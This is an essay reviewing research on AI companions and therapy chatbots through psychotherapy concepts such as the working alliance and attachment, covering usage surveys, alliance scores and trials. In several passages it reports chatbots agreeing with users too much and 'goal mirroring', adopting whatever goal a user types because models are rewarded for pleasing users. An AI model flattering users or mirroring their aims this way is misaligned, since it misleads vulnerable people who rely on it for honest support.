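# Attachment to AI Companions Through the Lens of Psychotherapy Research: Alliance, Rupture and Endings

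## AI companions and the ideas borrowed from psychotherapy

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, a partner or someone to confide in. Some companies, including Replika and Character.AI, sell chatbots for this purpose. Some people instead use a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude as a companion. Users of both kinds describe affection and trust, and some describe grief when a company changes or withdraws the product.

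Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades studying how the relationship between client and therapist forms, comes under strain, recovers and ends. Their concepts may help explain what happens between people and AI companions. They may also mislead, since most people who talk to a companion have not entered treatment.

### What counts as a companion

Researchers and legislators disagree about whether design or use makes a chatbot a companion. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, define a companion by its design, as a chatbot that gives empathetic replies rather than an assistant's neutral ones, has no task to finish, and is intended to form a lasting relationship. By that definition, ChatGPT is not a companion, however people use it. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, count a general model such as ChatGPT as a companion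 when users give it a persona, supply it with memory and keep the relationship going themselves.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) uses a third test, capability. It covers any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service or productivity, along with some video-game characters and voice speakers. A general assistant that people also confide in does not fit those exemptions easily. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's law of the same year is slightly narrower because it refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted.

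For a study of attachment, use is a better test than branding of whether a chatbot is a companion, because the bond depends on what the person does with it. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users at length. Branding predicted the main use fairly well, but some people used Replika as a writing assistant and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. A drawback of defining companions by use is that most surveys cannot distinguish a relationship from a single late-night conversation about a break-up.

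### How many adults use one

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a census-matched sample of 2,028 adults in Britain, taken before a trial began. A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use (68%) involved general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, while 5% involved products built for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have used AI for these purposes.

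The widely cited American figure for AI companion use is 27%. It comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center on a poll that YouGov conducted in May 2026. The pollsters counted as a "companion user" any adult internet user who used a language model at least occasionally and had turned to AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. In the full tables, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, entertainment was the most common purpose, at 66% of these users, followed by personal advice at 38%, discussing feelings at 32%, company when lonely at 20% and romantic chat at 9%. When asked to describe the relationship, 45% chose "just a tool", and 17% said the AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidant.

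Press accounts of the 27% figure tend to omit that it includes entertainment use. Boles (2026), writing in the *Harvard Gazette* (*Chatbot attachment issues*), described the 27% as people who use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Narrower questions produce much smaller figures. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice (one in five among those under 30). The share using them for companionship was 4%, according to the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

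These surveys agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. A third of Elon's 27% discussed their feelings with AI, or about 9% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 10%. A fifth of the 27% turned to it when lonely, or about 5%, close to Pew's 4%. So roughly one American adult in ten uses AI for emotional support and one in twenty for company. The British figure of 33% is higher partly because the question combined three purposes and counted people who had used AI this way only once in a year.

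### What produces a persona

Users meet a companion as one consistent character, its persona. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) points out that this character is made of parts that can change independently and sometimes come from different companies.

The model is the trained network that generates the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes training as a two-stage process in which the model first learns to simulate many characters, and its developers then bring out and refine one of them, the Assistant. If this account is right, a new model can have a different default character even when everything around it stays the same.

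Instructions are text the model receives along with the conversation. The provider writes some of them, and the user can often add more. In Elon's poll, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 16% had set its personality traits. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI, some participants wrote down their companion's traits, while others wanted to discover its character gradually through conversation.

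Memory is the store of notes and past exchanges that the software feeds back to the model, so that a companion can refer on Friday to what its user wrote on Monday. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, without running them, and compared companions with assistants built on the same machinery. The assistants used memory to track tasks, while the companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the state of the relationship, which the user may never have confirmed.

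Filters block or redirect certain content. A stricter filter can make a companion refuse to discuss a subject it discussed readily the week before.

The provider can revise each of these parts without asking users. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), users typically have no real say in updates, no record of what changed and no way to decline. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a provider altered or ended people's companions.

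The users described in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) distinguish the companion from the model it runs on, and they save chat logs, character descriptions and snapshots of memory in the hope of rebuilding the same companion elsewhere. The ten women Feng and colleagues interviewed had modified or built their own systems, with memory files outside the provider's app, though six of them had never programmed before. This preserves the memory and part of the instructions, but the company still controls the model and its filters unless the user runs a downloadable model on their own machine.

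### Four ideas from therapy

Take an invented case. A man stops driving after a crash and starts to see a therapist once a week.

The *working alliance* is the agreement between client and therapist on goals and tasks, together with an emotional bond. For example, a client who stopped driving after a crash agrees with his therapist that he will drive to work again by spring (the goal) and that he will practise short routes and talk through the crash (the tasks). He also comes to trust her (the bond).

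*Attachment* is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to a particular figure, turns to that figure in distress and is upset by separation. For example, a patient wants to ring his therapist before anyone else after a near miss at a junction, and her August holiday unsettles him. This attachment can help the treatment. It becomes dependence if he keeps relying on her after it has stopped helping him, or if the relationship crowds out the other people in his life.

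A *rupture* is a breakdown in the agreement on goals or tasks, or a strain in the bond. For example, a therapist suggests driving on the motorway before her client is ready. He says that sounds fine and then cancels the next session, which therapists call withdrawal. If he had angrily told her that she never listens, they would call it confrontation. She repairs the rupture by asking about the cancellation, admitting that she pushed, and changing the plan with him.

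*Termination* is the ending of therapy, whether therapist and client plan it together, one of them chooses it or circumstances force it. In this example, once the client is driving again, they plan a final session two months away, meet less often, and talk about what stopping will be like.

### The argument from analogy, and where it could break

The case for applying these ideas to AI companions rests on features that companions share with therapists. Both are available to the person, hear things the person tells few others, and focus on that person's needs. In therapy, relationships with these features lead to trust, attachment, ruptures and distress at endings. By this reasoning, relationships with companions should too, and whatever predicts a good or bad course in therapy may also predict how a relationship with a companion goes.

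There is decent evidence that AI companions and therapy share these features. Manoli and colleagues found that users of both ChatGPT and Replika valued constant availability and what the researchers call inexhaustible tolerance. In Elon's poll, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. Users also see that the relationship is one-sided. One respondent in that poll objected that the AI gets no self-worth from how people feel about it, and that giving to others is an important part of real relationships. This objection weakens the comparison with friendship but not the one with therapy, since a client is not supposed to look after the therapist.

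Therapy is also a closer match for AI companionship than the parasocial relationship, the one-sided bond that viewers form with a television character. De Freitas and colleagues note that, unlike most objects of such bonds, a companion replies immediately, tailors its replies to the user and appears to care.

The comparison is weak on causation, because features that companions share with therapists support a prediction only if those features are what help clients improve. If clients who trust their therapist improve because trust keeps them doing difficult exercises, a companion that earned the same trust but set no exercises would provide the bond without the improvement. Availability is also only partly similar. A companion answers even at three in the morning, whereas the man in the example sees his therapist for an hour a week and must manage the remaining days himself, which may be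 part of how he gets better.

Beyond this, companions differ from therapists in four respects, and each could break the analogy at a different place.

- **No agreed treatment.** The driver and his therapist could both state what they were working on. Most companion users have agreed on nothing of the kind, so two of the three parts of the alliance, goals and tasks, have no obvious counterpart.
- **No trained judgement.** A therapist learns when to press, when to back off and when reassurance would do harm. A companion's replies come from training and instructions that may have had quite other purposes, and 35% of the companion users in Elon's poll said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.
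- **No planned end.** Therapy that works makes itself unnecessary. De Freitas and colleagues list among Replika's prices a lifetime subscription at $299.99, a product with no counterpart in a therapist's practice.
- **A commercial owner who can intervene.** Money alone is not the difference, since therapists charge fees and clinics close. But a clinic cannot alter a therapist's manner overnight while the sessions carry on. Lange argues that a companion's provider can determine how it responds, change those responses and end it altogether, and that no outsider holds all three powers over a party to an ordinary human relationship.

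The lack of treatment and of judgement mainly affects whether a companion helps its user. The open-endedness of the relationship and the owner's power over it mainly affect how it ends. Therapy research may have least to offer on these endings, because a therapist who ends treatment is at least present with the client when it happens.

### How to read the studies

Much of the evidence on both therapy and companions is correlational. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together across a group of people. It runs from −1, where one falls in exact step as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to +1, where both rise in exact step. If trust in a therapist and improvement correlate at *r* = 0.3, about 60% of the clients with above-average trust also improve more than average, compared with 50% by chance. Squaring *r* gives the share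 of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, here 9%. That relation is real but modest, and it doesn't show what causes what. If heavy users of companions are lonelier than other people, the companions may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to the companions, or a bereavement may have led to both.

In a longitudinal survey, the same people answer the same questions several times over weeks or years, so researchers can see whether companion use rises before or after loneliness does. Knowing the order helps narrow down the explanations, but an outside event can still drive both.

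A randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance. For example, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including initial loneliness, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the version they used. A trial supports conclusions only about the conditions it compares, so one that compares warm and cold chatbots can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Trials also can't reproduce a two-year romance that a person chose, because participants don't choose what they are assigned.

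When a provider changes a companion without warning, researchers can rarely interview users beforehand, so they study existing public posts. Boles describes how De Freitas and his team classified the wording of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days on either side of two updates. A simple before-and-after comparison like this can mistake an existing trend for an effect. *Large Language Lovers* therefore estimates separately whether the tone of posts shifted abruptly at the change and whether its trend changed afterwards. Do and colleagues also use posts from unrelated communities to subtract changes that affected everyone at the time.

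Even so, such studies measure language, not clinical condition, and De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are self-selected and probably heavier users than most. An update can also draw upset people who seldom posted before to a forum, making the average post more negative even if no individual's mood has changed. Do and colleagues also included a change only if they could document a negative reaction to it or if users had lost access to a companion altogether, so their averages describe the updates that people minded.

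## The working alliance, and whether a chatbot can be party to one

Psychoanalysts first used the idea of an alliance to describe the real, practical side of the relationship between patient and analyst. In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin redefined it in terms of goals, tasks and bond so that it would fit any kind of therapy. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano and Muran, 2024) describes the bond as one of mutual trust and respect.

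Bordin put more weight on mutuality than his predecessors had. A patient who merely goes along with the therapist's plan has not agreed to it. He also thought that technique and relationship were inseparable. The man who stopped driving after his crash can agree to practise short routes only if his therapist proposes it, and he is more likely to keep practising if he trusts her reasons. Both points matter for chatbots, because a chatbot may merely go along with its user and a companion may offer no technique at all.

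### How researchers score an alliance

In the 1980s, Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg turned Bordin's definition into a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI). Its 12-item short form, the WAI-SR, has four statements each on goals, tasks and the bond. The client marks how often each statement is true, from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). One goal statement is that client and therapist agree on what the client should work on. One task statement is that the sessions give the client new ways of looking at the problem. Two of the bond statements are that the therapist appreciates the client and that the therapist still cares when the client does things the therapist disapproves of.

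Suppose the driver gives the goal items 4, 4, 5 and 3, an average of 4.00. He gives the task items 3, 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.50, because he is not yet convinced that short routes will help. He gives the bond items 3, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.00. His twelve answers add up to 46, so his overall score is 46 ÷ 12 = 3.83.

Client and therapist can each fill in a form about their alliance. *CARE* (2026), a paper on assessing alliance with language models, reports that the two versions differ only in their grammatical subject. A researcher can therefore compare the two people's answers about the same alliance, including whether both think they agree. The chatbot studies below rely only on users' ratings.

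### What the alliance predicts in human therapy

Clients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more. A meta-analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients found a correlation of *r* = 0.28 between alliance and outcome (cited in Høgenhaug, Kongerslev and Kjaersdam Telléus, 2024, *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*). About 8% of the variation in outcome is therefore associated with variation in the alliance (0.28² ≈ 0.078).

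That is a small share for something therapists regard as central, but few findings in psychotherapy research have been replicated so often. Researchers disagree about what explains it. Improvement may come first. If the driver sleeps better after two sessions, he may credit his therapist and rate her more highly in week three, and he may keep improving for the same reason he began to improve, whatever that was. His early rating would then predict his recovery without contributing to it.

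Another possibility is that clients differ in how easily they trust people. Suppose one client rates the alliance at 4.5 every week, another rates it at 3.0 every week, and the first recovers faster. She may trust people more easily, and may therefore have friends who help her recover. Zilcha-Mano and Muran call this stable part of the alliance trait-like, and the rises and falls within one client's treatment state-like. To study the state-like part, researchers compare each client with himself. If the second client's rating goes from 3.0 to 3.6 in week five and his anxiety drops in week six, his general capacity for trust cannot explain the change, since it was the same in both weeks. An earlier improvement could still explain it, unless the researchers also account for how he was feeling before the rating rose.

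Zilcha-Mano and Muran think the research that makes such comparisons increasingly supports a causal role for the alliance. In one study they cite, from 2000, Jacques Barber and colleagues found that alliance predicted outcome beyond the symptom change that had already occurred. Høgenhaug and colleagues are more reserved, pointing out that a strong predictor does not explain why or how a treatment works. They also consider the processes behind a good alliance poorly understood. It seems likely that the alliance contributes to outcome, but how much of the 8% it causes is still unknown.

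Who rates the alliance may also matter. *Exploring the Mediating Role of Working Alliance in a Peer Support Intervention* reports on older adults with depression who met trained peer coaches for eight weeks, with both sides rating the alliance. In the coaches' ratings, agreement on goals accounted for part of the fall in depression, but the bond and agreement on tasks did not. The coaches also rated the alliance lower than the participants did throughout. This is a single programme, but it suggests that the helper's view of the goals can be informative about the outcome.

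### Alliance scores for therapy chatbots

The first widely noticed alliance scores came from users of Woebot and Wysa, two apps offering exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and action. Neither app relied on a language model to compose its replies freely. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) reports WAI-SR scores from people who had signed up for Woebot by themselves. Within five days of starting, their scores were comparable to those published for individual and group CBT. Darcy, Daniels and their colleagues were all employees of Woebot's maker, which has since closed the app.

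*Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) used an alliance questionnaire with the word "therapist" replaced by "Wysa" in each item. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa. Within five days of installing the app, 1,205 new users with symptoms of anxiety or depression gave an average score of 3.64. Three days later, the 226 who answered again averaged 3.75, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

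Clare, a later system, talks with users by phone or text and runs on a language model that its developers adapted for mental health support. Its 527 initial users gave it an average score of 3.76 within days, a little above Wysa's. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, then followed the same group for eight weeks. Of the 348 people who actively used Clare, 53 qualified for the four-week analysis, which required continued use and a completed questionnaire, and 21 qualified for the eight-week analysis.

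The people who remained had given below-average alliance ratings at the start. In the first days, the 53 rated the alliance at 3.20 and the 21 rated it at 2.91, compared with 3.76 for the whole group. If a strong early alliance kept people using Clare, their ratings should have been above average. A high score after three to five days may mostly reflect a pleasant first impression. After four weeks the 53 gave a slightly higher rating of 3.40, though the rise could be chance. They also reported less social anxiety, greater satisfaction with life and slightly more loneliness. None of these changes can be credited to Clare, because there was no control group and so few of the original users were left.

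The highest scores come from Ash, an app whose maker, Slingshot AI, trained its model on transcripts from mental health care. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, and their average alliance score at week 6 was 3.96. Some of the researchers were company employees. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested another chatbot, Therabot, in a trial with 106 people. Its users felt they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

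Chatbots without a language model can also score highly. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) reports on 117 people with cancer who used CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation exercises. Its coach, Lumy, follows fixed rules. Users rated their bond with Lumy at 4.04, almost the same as the rating for Ash.

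The subscales are more informative than the totals. The goal and task figures for Wysa are averages of the item scores that Beatty and colleagues published.

| Chatbot | When users answered | Goal | Task | Bond | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | Within 5 days | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| CanRelax | Week 4 | 3.46 | 2.79 | 4.04 | 3.43 |
| Clare (53 remaining users) | Week 4 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
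| Ash | Week 6 | 3.97 | 3.81 | 4.09 | 3.96 |

For all four systems, bond scores are highest and task scores lowest. People warm to these chatbots more readily than they become convinced that the exercises will change anything. Clients of human therapists may show the same pattern, so it does not by itself set chatbots apart, but it does mean that much of a respectable total score can come from the bond.

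### Whether the scores predict improvement

Liking a chatbot matters to treatment mainly if people who like it improve more. The result most like the one from human therapy comes from the Ash pilot, where Hull and colleagues found that alliance at week 2 accounted for 9% of the variation in improvement in depression by week 6 and 11% for anxiety (correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33). Some people may already have begun to feel better by week 2, though, so as in human therapy, it is unclear whether the alliance led to improvement or improvement strengthened the alliance. The pilot also had no control group, and the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding.

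The Clare data look weaker, with correlations between alliance and depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety all 0.20 or less in size. A sample of only 53 people could easily show correlations that low even if the true correlation were 0.28, so the result neither contradicts nor supports the Ash pilot.

In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to one of two AI therapies or a waiting list. Both therapies ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model. One followed CBT and the other psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the feelings and patterns behind a person's anxiety. Users rated the alliance each week on a six-item scale with a maximum of 30, and the average rose from about 22 in week 1 to about 25 in week 4. Among the 38 people in the analysis, those with a stronger alliance in week 4 tended to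 finish with less social anxiety, but the association was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The sample was only large enough to reliably detect an effect twice that size. Because the week 4 rating came at the end of treatment, a stronger alliance could as easily have been a result of improvement as a cause.

The same trial suggests that a high alliance score is not a reliable sign of effective treatment. At the end of the four weeks, neither therapy had reduced social anxiety significantly more than waiting had. A month later, the psychodynamic version had reduced it more than waiting and the CBT version had not, although users had rated their alliance with both about equally.

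A much larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot platform, group therapy or a waiting list. After twelve weeks, anxiety had fallen more in the chatbot group than in either of the others. The published abstract reports a standardised coefficient of −0.58 between perceived alliance and symptom improvement. That would be a very strong relation, with a student one standard deviation higher on alliance being more than half a standard deviation lower on symptoms.

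That coefficient is probably the link between engagement with the platform and symptoms, which ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives as −0.58. The article also reports that alliance was linked to engagement (0.31) and, through engagement, indirectly to symptoms (−0.18). The arithmetic supports this reading, since 0.31 × −0.58 is −0.18. Students who felt more allied with the chatbot therefore tended to use it more, and those who used it more tended to improve more.

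The trial's design limits what we can conclude even from this smaller figure. According to ReachMD, Shoshani and colleagues adapted 15 items about warmth, empathy and professionalism rather than using the WAI. These items come closer to measuring the bond than agreement on goals or tasks. The platform, Kai.ai, also has a human support team on call at all hours, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, and HCPLive identifies Shoshani as the platform's chief psychologist. Most importantly, the trial randomized access to the chatbot, not how close students felt to it. It is therefore good evidence that the platform reduced anxiety, but its evidence about the alliance is only correlational.

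The CanRelax study has a better sequence because it measured alliance at week 4 and distress at week 10. After adjusting for initial distress, age, sex and how much people expected the app to help, Schläpfer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.18 between alliance and later distress, with a margin of error that just reached zero. Agreement on tasks (−0.20) and agreement on goals (−0.19) were both associated with lower distress, but the bond was not clearly associated with it (−0.10). The margins overlap, so this sample cannot establish that the bond matters less. But Schläpfer and colleagues note that earlier studies of digital treatment also found the task items to be better predictors, and they offer three explanations. So many users gave the bond top marks that there was little variation to correlate with distress. A warm bond may also result from early improvement. Finally, the alliance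 may work by strengthening coping resources, such as control over one's emotions and confidence in one's abilities, which might have more to do with tasks and goals than with the bond.

The relationship between alliance and use is also unclear. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) found that heavier users of Ash reported a slightly stronger alliance after four weeks. The study measured alliance with one item, on shared goals, and its sample of 1,284 included only people who completed the week-4 questionnaire. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) also found a preliminary link between alliance and engagement, in a Belgian survey of 349 people who used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support. But among Clare's remaining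 users, those who sent more messages rated the alliance lower.

Together, the studies make it plausible that alliance with a chatbot predicts improvement about as modestly as it does in human therapy. None shows that the alliance causes the improvement. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign users to versions of a chatbot that differ only in something that builds alliance, such as whether the chatbot sets goals with its user.

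### The case for calling it an alliance

Set out as an argument, the case that users have a working alliance with these chatbots has four premises:

1. A working alliance consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and a bond.
2. The client's form of the WAI measures whether these are present.
3. Users of therapy chatbots give scores similar to those that clients give therapists.
4. Higher scores go with more improvement for chatbot users, as they do for clients.

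If all four are true, it would be odd not to call the relationship an alliance. The evidence that the scores are similar is reasonably good, although researchers have mostly compared chatbot users with clients in other published studies, who may differ in how ill they were and how long they had been in treatment. As described above, the evidence linking the scores to improvement is weak. Most critics, however, object to inferring an alliance from a score on the questionnaire.

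Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argues that agreement is meaningful only if disagreement was possible. Suppose the driver tells his therapist that he wants to arrange his life so that he never has to drive again. She may object that this would leave his fear as it is. If they then settle on driving to work by spring, her agreement is meaningful because she could have refused. A chatbot that adopts whatever goal its user types in does not agree in this sense. Brünahl calls this behavior goal mirroring, and thinks today's language models do it because their developers reward them for pleasing users. He would reserve alliance scales for systems that can challenge a user and repair the ruptures that follow, and he thinks no current chatbot qualifies.

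That is too sweeping as a description of every current system. Hull and colleagues used software to classify what Ash did in conversation and had clinicians check a sample. They found that Ash tried to help the user reconsider a thought in 45.5% of the segments, which goes beyond reflecting the user. But empathic validation appeared in 97.1% of segments, and encouraging someone to reconsider a thought is milder than refusing to endorse a goal.

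Brünahl's criterion is more useful than his verdict because researchers can test for it without deciding whether a chatbot has a mind. In therapy, an agreed goal determines what the next session is for and gives the therapist grounds to object when the client drifts from it. A chatbot could use a goal the same way if it remembered the goal, chose exercises to suit it, and held to it when the user wanted to give up on a bad evening. The Swedish trial suggests how current systems can fall short. Some participants complained that the AI lost track of what they had told it or repeated exercises. One found it overwhelming that the app kept responding no matter what, and wanted it to limit daily use, as a therapist limits contact by ending each session.

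The questionnaire's wording raises another difficulty, because the bond items make sense only if the other party has attitudes towards the client. Wysa's users gave their highest rating, 4.40, to the statement that they and Wysa respected each other, and 3.86 to the statement that Wysa cared for them even when it disapproved of what they did. Yet Wysa's staff had written its replies in advance, and the program neither respected nor disapproved of anyone. Either users took the statement about respect more loosely, perhaps to mean that Wysa was polite, or they believed something untrue. Either way, the rating does not mean what it would mean for a therapist, so equal scores for Wysa and a therapist would not necessarily show equal alliances.

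The task items largely avoid this problem, so they transfer most safely to chatbots, but they are also the items on which chatbots do worst. Users can judge whether the sessions have made them clearer about how to change, whatever they think a chatbot is. Wysa's users gave that item 2.92, their lowest rating.

Critics also suspect that the relationship comes from the users themselves. In *A bridge, not a destination*, Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026) suggest that a digital alliance may reflect qualities users project onto a system rather than anything mutual. Schäfer and colleagues likewise caution that Clare's scores may reflect expectations, satisfaction or the habit of treating software as human. Some findings are consistent with this. CanRelax users who expected more from the app before they started reported a stronger alliance later. Ash's users had little time to agree on goals before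 they were surveyed, shortly after their first session, yet they rated "mutually agreed upon goals" at 3.38 out of 5.

But projection cannot fully explain these bonds, because what the chatbot does also matters. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025), 26 students used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each. Eighteen reported a bond, or a tentative one, with at least one of the chatbots, and eight reported none. Their reasons had much to do with whether the software led the conversation or let them lead, whether they could type freely, and whether its advice worked. If users were only projecting, switching chatbots should have made little difference.

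### What the client's perception can and cannot establish

Defenders of the scores can reasonably reply that the client's form has only ever measured the client's perception. Clients misread their therapists too. The driver may feel that his therapist is fond of him when she is tired and distracted, and researchers still use his rating. Psychodynamic therapists even expect clients to project old conflicts onto them. If perceived alliance helps to predict who recovers in ordinary therapy despite such errors, then perceived alliance with a chatbot deserves the same attention, whatever the chatbot does or doesn't experience.

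This reply works for predicting improvement, but it changes the conclusion. The argument was meant to show that chatbot users have a working alliance, and the reply supports only the claim that they perceive one. In human therapy this difference is often harmless because there is a second person to notice it. If the driver believes they are working towards motorway driving and his therapist believes they are working on his marriage, one of them will eventually bring it up. The peer-support study gives some indication of what is lost when nobody can do this, because the coaches' view of the goals helped to explain improvement in that study.

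So the word "alliance" fits a therapy chatbot in a limited sense. Users can feel allied with it, and that feeling may weakly predict how well they will do. Researchers would have to examine what the system does over weeks of conversation to establish whether it also keeps to a shared purpose, because a user questionnaire can't show this.

### A strong bond with nothing to work on

All of these systems are meant to improve mental health, so their users at least have a purpose to agree or disagree about. Romantic companions are a harder case. An invented user, a widow who spends every evening talking to a Replika partner, gives the bond items 5, 5, 5 and 4. The goal items puzzle her, and she answers 1, 1, 1 and 2. On the task items, she gives a 3 for new ways of looking at her problems, which the conversations sometimes offer, and a 1 for each of the others. Her bond score is 4.75, higher than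 the driver's with his therapist, but her overall score is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.50.

By Bordin's definition, she has the bond but lacks the agreement on goals and tasks that makes an alliance a *working* one. If she rated more generously, her total score could easily hide this. Schäfer and colleagues count 3.45 or above as a high alliance. Someone who gives all four bond items a 5 reaches that mark with an average of only 2.75 on the other eight, which is below "fairly often". Anyone who gives the WAI-SR to companion users should therefore report the three subscales separately.

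The widow arguably has a goal, to be less lonely, and a task, to talk every evening, which she and her companion have never needed to spell out. Many clients begin therapy with goals no clearer than that. But a therapist would soon ask what being less lonely would look like, and whether talking every evening was bringing it closer. If neither the widow nor her companion ever asks, neither has an occasion to discover that the task isn't working. The companion keeps her company, but the goal is hers rather than one they share.

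If agreement on goals and tasks is what links alliance to recovery, the strength of her bond with the companion should do little to predict whether her grief eases or her circle of friends grows. The CanRelax result is consistent with this, though Lumy is a relaxation coach, not a companion. Her bond may better predict how much she uses the app. The Israeli students who rated their chatbot as warmer and more empathetic used it more, and greater use was associated with improvement, but their platform delivered a treatment. The alliance research gives no reason to expect that more time with a companion that offers no treatment will give her anything beyond its company.

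That research also gives no reason to think a chatbot's company worthless. Bordin's model concerns change towards a goal, and an evening's conversation can be pleasant or consoling without changing anything. Researchers could test whether the model applies to companionship by giving companion users the three subscales, waiting some months, and seeing which of them predicted a fall in loneliness. If the bond alone predicted it, among people with no agreed goals or tasks, the working alliance would be the wrong model for companionship, and a theory of attachment would fit better.

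## Attachment to a helper, and when it becomes dependence

The widow who talks to her Replika partner every evening has no agreed goals or tasks with it, but attachment theory can still describe her bond with it. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory to explain why infants cling to the people who look after them, and psychologists later extended it to adults, including clients in therapy. It also helps explain why a person might keep returning to a helper that has stopped helping.

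### What makes a bond an attachment

Psychologists identify an attachment by the part the other party plays in a person's life. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers:

- **Proximity maintenance:** the person tries to stay close to the figure, physically or emotionally.
- **Safe haven:** the person turns to the figure for comfort when distressed.
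- **Secure base:** knowing the figure is there, the person feels safe enough to explore and act independently.
- **Separation distress:** the figure's absence or loss brings sadness and longing.

The driver from the earlier example uses his therapist as a safe haven when he wants to call her after a near miss. He uses her as a secure base if he tries the ring road on Tuesday because he knows he can tell her about it on Thursday. The secure base matters most for his recovery because it gets him driving again without her.

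Attachment involves more than the bond in a working alliance. A client can like and trust a therapist without ever wanting to turn to her when he is frightened. The bond items of the Working Alliance Inventory therefore capture only one aspect of attachment, according to *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the German adaptation*, a study of a questionnaire about clients' attachment to therapists.

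A parasocial relationship can include attachment but doesn't have to. A viewer may simply be fond of a television detective, but if she puts on old episodes whenever she is upset, the detective is also a safe haven for her. Attachment doesn't imply dependence either, since someone can be strongly attached to a helper who still does them good. People can also depend on a helper they don't much care for.

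### How clients become attached to therapists

In his 1988 book *A Secure Base*, Bowlby argued that therapy invites attachment. *Enhancing the "Broaden and Build" Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* explains that clients usually arrive in distress, which makes people look for protection, and that they see the therapist as "stronger and wiser". In *Attachment Theory and the Psychotherapy Relationship* (2015), a review of the research, the psychologist Brent Mallinckrodt adds that this doesn't always happen, because some treatments are too short and some clients keep their distance.

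Mallinckrodt and two colleagues built the Client Attachment to Therapist Scale from more than 130 clients' responses to a large pool of statements. The responses formed three patterns. Secure clients find the therapist dependable, avoidant clients hold back, and preoccupied clients want more closeness than therapy offers.

Clients who were secure in their other relationships tended to form secure attachments to their therapists and stronger alliances with them. Those who were anxious about their relationships tended to do worse in treatment. Mallinckrodt calls this the rich getting richer, though the meta-analyses behind these findings covered only 14 to 24 studies each. If the same pattern holds for AI companions, the users who most need a secure base may have the most difficulty using a companion as one.

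When no secure figure is available, people tend to cope in one of two ways. Some intensify their distress and seek constant closeness (hyperactivation), while others push the need away and avoid intimacy (deactivation). Mallinckrodt and a colleague drew on interviews with 12 experienced therapists to develop the idea that therapists should adjust the *therapeutic distance*. The therapist gradually becomes less available to a hyperactivating client, as far as his frustration allows, so that he discovers he can manage. She gradually moves closer to a deactivating client, as far as his anxiety allows.

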